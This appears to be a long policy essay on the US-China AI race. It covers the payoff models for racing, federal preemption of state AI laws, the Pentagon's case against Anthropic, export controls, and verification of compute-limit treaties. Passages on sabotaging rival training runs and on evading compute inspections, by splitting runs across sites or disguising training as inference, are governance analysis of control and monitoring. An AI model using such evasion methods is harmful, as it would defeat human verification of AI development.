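| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
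| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2.6 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −1 |
| Races | Races | 2 | −0.4 |

If a country trusts its rival to hold back, it now does better by holding back too. But if the rival races, racing is still the less bad choice. Holding back is better in both cases only if the risk from a joint race is above 25%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a good answer to the claim that racing is always best, but a weaker one for a government that is sure its rival is racing. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a government can influence its opponent's choice through cooperation and deterrence.

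### Whether a lead would last

Abiri thinks technical leads disappear too quickly to justify giving up safeguards. He notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This figure dates from early 2025 and comes from a website where people choose between two models' answers, so it is weak evidence of how many months one country is ahead. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. This is consistent with Amodei's estimate, so the gap seems to be short, though it hasn't closed.

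People who favour racing can accept these figures because they expect progress to speed up. If AI took over AI research and made it ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old rate. The record since 2023 isn't enough to tell whether that will happen.

Even a large lead in AI might not give a country military control over its rivals, because it would still have to procure and produce new weapons. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the loser of the race could still deter an attack. But a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might fire first in a crisis.

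### Whether China is racing

Chinese policy offers some support for Rendall and colleagues' doubts about this. A plan that China's government published in August 2025 focused on spreading AI through the economy and set no target for building AGI first. This evidence is limited, because a government wouldn't publish plans for a secret military project, and some Chinese developers openly say they are pursuing AGI.

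Evidence that the United States is racing is easier to find than evidence that China is. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan.

### What regulation costs

Abiri argues that good regulation often helps an industry, because companies hesitate to invest when they can't tell what the law will hold them liable for. Much of the research he draws on is about environmental law, including a review that found its effects on competitiveness were generally small.

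This is convincing for the state disclosure laws, which cost a large developer little and don't delay its models. China has also required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023, and its developers have stayed within months of American developers. The evidence is much less relevant to a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, because such a rule is meant to slow developers down.

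A government could therefore fully accept the argument for racing and still require incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections. But the Trump administration has campaigned against state AI laws in general, including laws that barely affect the speed of development.

### Overriding state law

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

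An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already forbids what the state has done. It could argue that states may not regulate interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farms were outside California.

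In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

A lawsuit can achieve its aim before a judge rules on it. Colorado's 2024 act was meant to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. But Colorado's politicians had been trying to revise the act since it passed, so the suits may only have hurried them.

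Congress has the power to override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois acts. Trahan now wants stricter state rules to survive.

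*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an objection from Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, answers that inconsistent state laws are hardest on small companies. A national standard would also apply the same rule to every American developer. But if Congress sets a weak standard and forbids states to go further, it frees all five leading developers from stricter state rules at once.

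### Declining to enforce a law

The administration has avoided creating some duties that it would then have to enforce. For example, Trump's executive order of June 2026 left the sharing of models before release voluntary.

Presidents can also leave a statute unenforced, and since 1985 federal courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to act. After the Supreme Court upheld the law on TikTok in January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended the order for about a year while he arranged a sale. Apple and Google had removed the app from their American stores, but restored it after the attorney general assured them they would not be liable. Trump did this even though Congress had aimed the law at a Chinese-owned company, so a president may ignore a statute even without the fear of losing a race.

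Legislators can reduce this danger by allowing state attorneys general or injured people to sue as well, but they would still have to watch for exemptions. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Clean Air Act lets a president exempt polluters from certain limits if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires it. Trump used this power in 2025 to exempt dozens of coal-fired power stations. An AI law with similar wording could let a president exempt a training run by claiming that the country needed to win.

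### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments are also large customers and can use their contracts to weaken limits a company sets for itself. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes how this happened to Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Anthropic's later court petition, summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally declared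 the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the two declarations in separate courts and got opposite results.

The first statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract terms didn't fit that definition. She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order left the military free to choose another supplier but blocked wider measures, such as telling contractors not to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

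The second statute covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The decision depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the other statute, but it found no retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

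Her warning matters for safety laws. Some members of Congress want AI developers to build in a kill switch. On the majority's reading, a developer that did so and kept control of the switch could also be a supply chain risk, because the developer could stop the Pentagon's software from working.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

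The exclusion has not ruined Anthropic, whose reported valuation had passed $900 billion by the time of the ruling. A company more dependent on military contracts might have given in. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within about a day of the February announcement, although it said the agreement included similar limits.

### Emergency production powers

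In February, the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This law lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers'. Lawyers disagree about whether he could use it to make a company retrain a model without its usual restrictions, which would mean changing a product rather than delivering an existing one sooner.

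The act also protects companies from damages and penalties for actions they take to comply with an order under it. If a president urgently ordered a model and the developer skipped a safety step that state law requires, the developer could claim this protection.

The same act can support oversight. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used it to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office.

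### What has held the government back

Judge Lin stopped part of the campaign against Anthropic, and the Senate stopped the ten-year ban on state laws. Both decisions left in place limits that the president wanted to remove, though neither was an endorsement of strict regulation. Lin protected a company from the government, and many senators wanted to protect their states' powers.

States have continued to legislate despite the executive order, and the November 2026 elections strengthened the president's opponents in state government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 Democratic governors, six more than before, and new Democratic attorneys general in five states. These officials can sue both developers and the federal government.

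The Democrats' new majorities in Congress are too small to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto without Republican votes. Trump has threatened to veto their agenda, but he told Politico that he didn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything", according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*.

Without Trump's help, the new majority can refuse to override state laws, and its committees can force companies to hand over documents and executives to testify. Trump has begun to prepare for these demands. He directed federal contractors to tell the White House about requests from Congress and work with it on handling them, according to a summary in Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. That could slow an investigation of any developer with government contracts.

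Voters may do more than either party's leaders to change the president's calculation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. Some of the 56% may be angry about electricity bills and not care whether a developer waits 60 days before using a new model.

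### Paying for limits with chip controls

Amodei's plan to restrict China's access to advanced chips while American developers wait relies on the control that the United States and its allies have over most of the supply. If Chinese developers can't get enough chips, American developers can wait longer without falling behind.

If export controls slowed Chinese progress by a quarter, Chinese developers would fall three months further behind each year, enough to offset one 90-day wait. For a developer that released three frontier models a year and waited 90 days for each, the controls would need to slow Chinese progress by about three quarters, assuming the developer made no progress during the waits.

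Export controls also have to work. Singapore-based Megaspeed, a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The *New York Times* reported in October that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its board, according to Lau and colleagues. Members of both parties responded by trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill.

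Trump had already loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that China's victory would threaten America's survival. The government can't easily argue that a safety rule at home would shrink America's lead too much while it is letting China buy chips that help it catch up.

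The main objection to chip controls is that they intensify the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as a policy with two priorities, avoiding limits on oneself and slowing competitors down. By this definition, a country that combines domestic limits with export controls has dropped only the first. China may notice only the export controls and conclude that the United States wants permanent superiority. It would then have more reason to build its own chip industry and to put AGI ahead of other goals. Cut off from Taiwan's most advanced chips, China would also lose less if a war destroyed the factories that make them.

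If China is already racing, stricter controls probably add little provocation and may gain useful time, but if it isn't, they could help start the race they are supposed to make safe. The United States could reduce that danger by stating what would end the controls, such as a limit on Chinese training runs that outsiders could check. China would probably demand a similar limit on American training runs.

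## Agreements between states and how they could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit their training runs, each would need reason to believe the other was complying. No court can compel either of them to do so. Past arms limits held best when each side could detect a serious breach in time and retaliate, and an AI limit would have to meet the same two conditions.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

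The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

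Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the US-China dialogue on AI. They had held one session by late September and planned another before the end of November (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He has also suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These are sensible places to start, because neither government gains if a terrorist group gets such weapons.

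Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this promise, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be very hard, since an army could remove the human from the procedure on the first day of a war.

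Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit training, computing power or the use of AI to build better AI, and neither has offered to admit inspectors. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

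Everything agreed so far is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it requires neither side to give up much. The incident channel could still be valuable if it stopped a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, but that depends on somebody answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

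### When both sides would rather stop

The most hopeful argument for a deeper agreement is that winning the race could be as dangerous as losing it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But they argue that both are reasons not to race.

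If both are true, China would regard an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the Americans finished. The United States could escape this danger only in three cases. China might not grasp what superintelligence meant, but that contradicts the assumption. It might not know about the project, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or it might expect to win the race itself, in which case an American victory is far from assured. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country, so winning the race might end American democracy.

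Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country should prefer mutual restraint to racing, and will race only if it expects the other to. This is a good argument to make to someone who is certain that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but it is much weaker against a government that expects only a useful lead or trusts its engineers to keep control.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the argument a mathematical form. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a loss of control costs both states C, wherever it happens. If a state's safety level is s and its rival's is r, the state expects

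P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Racing against a state that pauses improves the odds of winning, and the improvement is larger when there is less uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Take two evenly matched states, with W = 1 and the lower of the two levels of uncertainty in the paper. Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formula then gives these payoffs:

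| What a state and its rival do | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

If losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If C is 3, each state does better by doing the same as its rival, so a moratorium can hold, but only if each side trusts the other. If C is 10, each state does better by pausing whatever the other does. The best strategy changes when C is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9.

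A large lead makes agreement harder. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is still 3. The leader prefers to pause even if the other side races, because it would still win 62% of the time and would win safely. The laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning. An American government with a comfortable lead might therefore find it easier to stop than to persuade China to stop too.

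These thresholds aren't estimates. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, and nobody knows how to measure C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see the cost as higher, citing polls, safety summits and President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed.

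In the model, a moratorium delays the race. Two states that pause still finish it eventually, and one of them wins it safely. The 0.50 in the table is an even chance of that prize. A permanent ban would remove the prize, so the result supports a delay for safety much better than it supports never building superintelligence.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A government that doesn't fear its own AI may still fear what a rival would do to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on that fear, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer.

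A country that saw a rival bidding for dominance would begin with espionage. It could then secretly sabotage training runs, perhaps through an insider, move on to overt cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every large project is vulnerable, a country gains nothing by starting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already roughly the situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke a response and to build data centres away from cities.

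This limit would enforce itself without a treaty, but it has serious problems. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an unmistakable attack. Here the threatened state would have to act first, against what looks like ordinary commercial work, and guess how close that work was to succeeding. If AI research speeds up suddenly, or the important advance is a better algorithm that wouldn't show in satellite photographs, the warning may come too late. An attack might also destroy the buildings but miss copies of the model stored elsewhere.

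The record of sabotage against nuclear programmes isn't encouraging. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq went on to build a larger programme in secret. The Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed many more. Both attacks delayed the programmes they targeted. But Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China do. A president who lost a $50 billion data centre to a Chinese missile would be under great pressure to respond in kind.

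Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence can work without a precise red line and that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest (2026) object in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the claim about trust overlooks the possibility of building it deliberately.

### Showing restraint first

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean the United States convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. This is narrower than slowing down and wouldn't limit any training runs, but it could remove one of China's reasons to race or to attack.

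They identify two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. If AI makes a country overwhelmingly powerful, penalties that matter to it today may no longer matter. Intentions also change, because officials leave office and power may change those who stay. Making a large sacrifice to show sincerity doesn't solve either problem. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from preventing an attack while it built its AI, so it would willingly make the same sacrifice and then break its promise.

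A penalty that applies only if a government breaks its promise works better in principle. The United States might put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it attacked another country's sovereignty, although there may be no sum large enough to outweigh the gains from world domination. The most reassuring step would be to make aggression impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with it. Patell and Guest point out that nobody can yet make models refuse reliably. China would also have to believe that the models it knew about would refuse and that the United States had no others.

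The paper concludes that restraint would be very hard to prove if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, but easier under realistic uncertainty. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then use the advantage to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 10%. If several modest measures reduced the 40% to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5%. Chinese leaders would not be completely reassured, but a preventive war might then look like the worse risk.

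One of these measures is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this less convincing, because a Chinese official who read the appeals court's judgment would have good reason to doubt that an American model would keep refusing once the Pentagon wanted its help.

### Counting chips and checking their work

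All three approaches work better if each government can see what the other is doing. Computing power is the obvious thing to inspect, for the same reasons it is useful for enforcing a permit law.

Inspectors would begin with the chip factories, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Sales records would give a rough count of how many chips each buyer owns, but would miss smuggled chips and might miss some that China makes for itself. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and were in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

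The next step is to find the buildings. A site with 50,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts of electricity, and its substations and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 needs about 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary warehouse. Those 1,000 chips would need years to reach 10^26 operations but only a month to reach 10^24, so a low limit on operations is harder to enforce than a high one.

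Inspectors then have to learn what the declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggests that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the record matched the snapshots. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a government used 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors with accurate logs from 60 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in that run.

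Most of the difficulty is in making chips keep logs that their owner can't alter, even with an intelligence agency's help. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one family of tamper-resistant hardware could take several years to develop. Older chips would need separate monitoring devices or would have to be retired.

Even genuine logs could be ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so much of the computing goes into generating answers, which from outside looks much like serving customers. A cheating party could also split a training run across several sites, or secretly improve an existing model instead of training a new one.

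Like weapons inspectors, AI inspectors would also learn things unrelated to cheating. A full training record contains a developer's most valuable methods. A data centre may hold customers' private data or run military software, and a visitor who learns how its power and cooling work also learns how to disable it. Verification therefore conflicts with the sabotage threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because a government that expects an attack on its data centres won't want the likely attacker to inspect them.

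To reveal less, the two governments could build a sealed facility together, repeat the sampled pieces of training inside it, and release only a yes or no answer. They could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which would make it much harder to train a very large model while still allowing the chips to serve customers. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This seems doubtful now that commercial developers are trying to build superintelligence in the same data centres that serve their customers.

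### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A fixed limit on computing power would become less effective over time, even if that power were counted perfectly. In 2024, researchers working with Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

If training efficiency kept doubling every eight months, a legal run of L operations would, after t months, achieve as much as a run of L × 2^(t/8) operations today. A limit of 10^24 operations would then allow the equivalent of 8 × 10^24 after two years and 10^26 after about four and a half. Estimates of the doubling time vary, so reaching the equivalent of 10^26 could take less than three years or nearly eight.

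The erosion might be slower in practice, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms and some improvements help only very large models. It might be faster if AI systems do more of the research. Either way, the parties would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would cover smaller data centres, which are easier to hide. If every reduction needed a unanimous vote, the treaty would probably fall behind the research.

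### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a full draft in November 2025 under the title *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. Its main limits are strict:

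| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed under monitoring |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect | Forbidden |

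The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's disclosure law and about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Existing models could stay in use. The limit on clusters is very low (16 H100s cost perhaps half a million dollars) because 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the ceiling. A cheat would therefore have to gather many more, which would give inspectors a chance to notice.

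The draft bans some research to limit improvements in algorithms. This ban is the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because ideas people carry in their heads are harder to detect than chips, which take up space and draw power. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect forbidden research. The ban would also require governments to suppress some scientific work, which American courts might well treat as a restriction on speech.

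Members would keep advanced chips from countries that didn't join. If a country persisted with dangerous development, the draft allows sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against the facilities. It therefore relies on much the same threat as *Superintelligence Strategy*. A treaty would be a real improvement, because it would define violations in advance and give a suspected country a chance to prove its innocence before anyone attacked. But the draft still doesn't explain who would attack a data centre in the United States or China.

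The institute's researchers think their agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but admit that the political will didn't exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. A year later, the two governments were still discussing how to compare tests.

### Whether human rights law already requires regulation

Some lawyers argue that human rights law already requires states to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, the expert panel that monitors the covenant, said in 2018 that governments must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from companies. If the heads of AI companies say publicly that their products might kill everyone, a government would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the threat.

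Courts have applied similar reasoning to other dangers. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people living nearby, because officials had known of the danger and done too little. In 2024 it held that Switzerland had violated older women's rights by failing to make adequate rules on climate change. The Swiss case is the closer precedent for AI, since the harm was partly in the future and no single country could prevent it.

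There is a fairly strong argument that the right to life obliges a government to take reasonable precautions against the dangers of AI, but the government would have a wide choice of precautions. Testing requirements and incident reports might be enough. A court would need to see much more agreement among experts about the danger before it read the right to life as requiring a limit on training, and a government could respond that slowing down would expose its people to a hostile rival.

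Enforcement is a bigger problem. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, with a declaration that people can't rely on it directly in American courts, and hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. The committee's conclusions aren't binding anyway. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and both have a veto in the Security Council. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on nuclear weapons and climate change, but neither government would have to follow it.

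They also seem unwilling to accept more supervision. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full, doesn't mention AI, but it calls state consent a principle "of paramount importance" and warns the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction.

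The duty may have more effect in Europe. Rulings of the European Court of Human Rights bind 46 countries, including Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. A British claimant could argue that purely voluntary testing fails to protect the right to life. Even if she won, Britain could choose its own remedy, and Google could move DeepMind's work to California.
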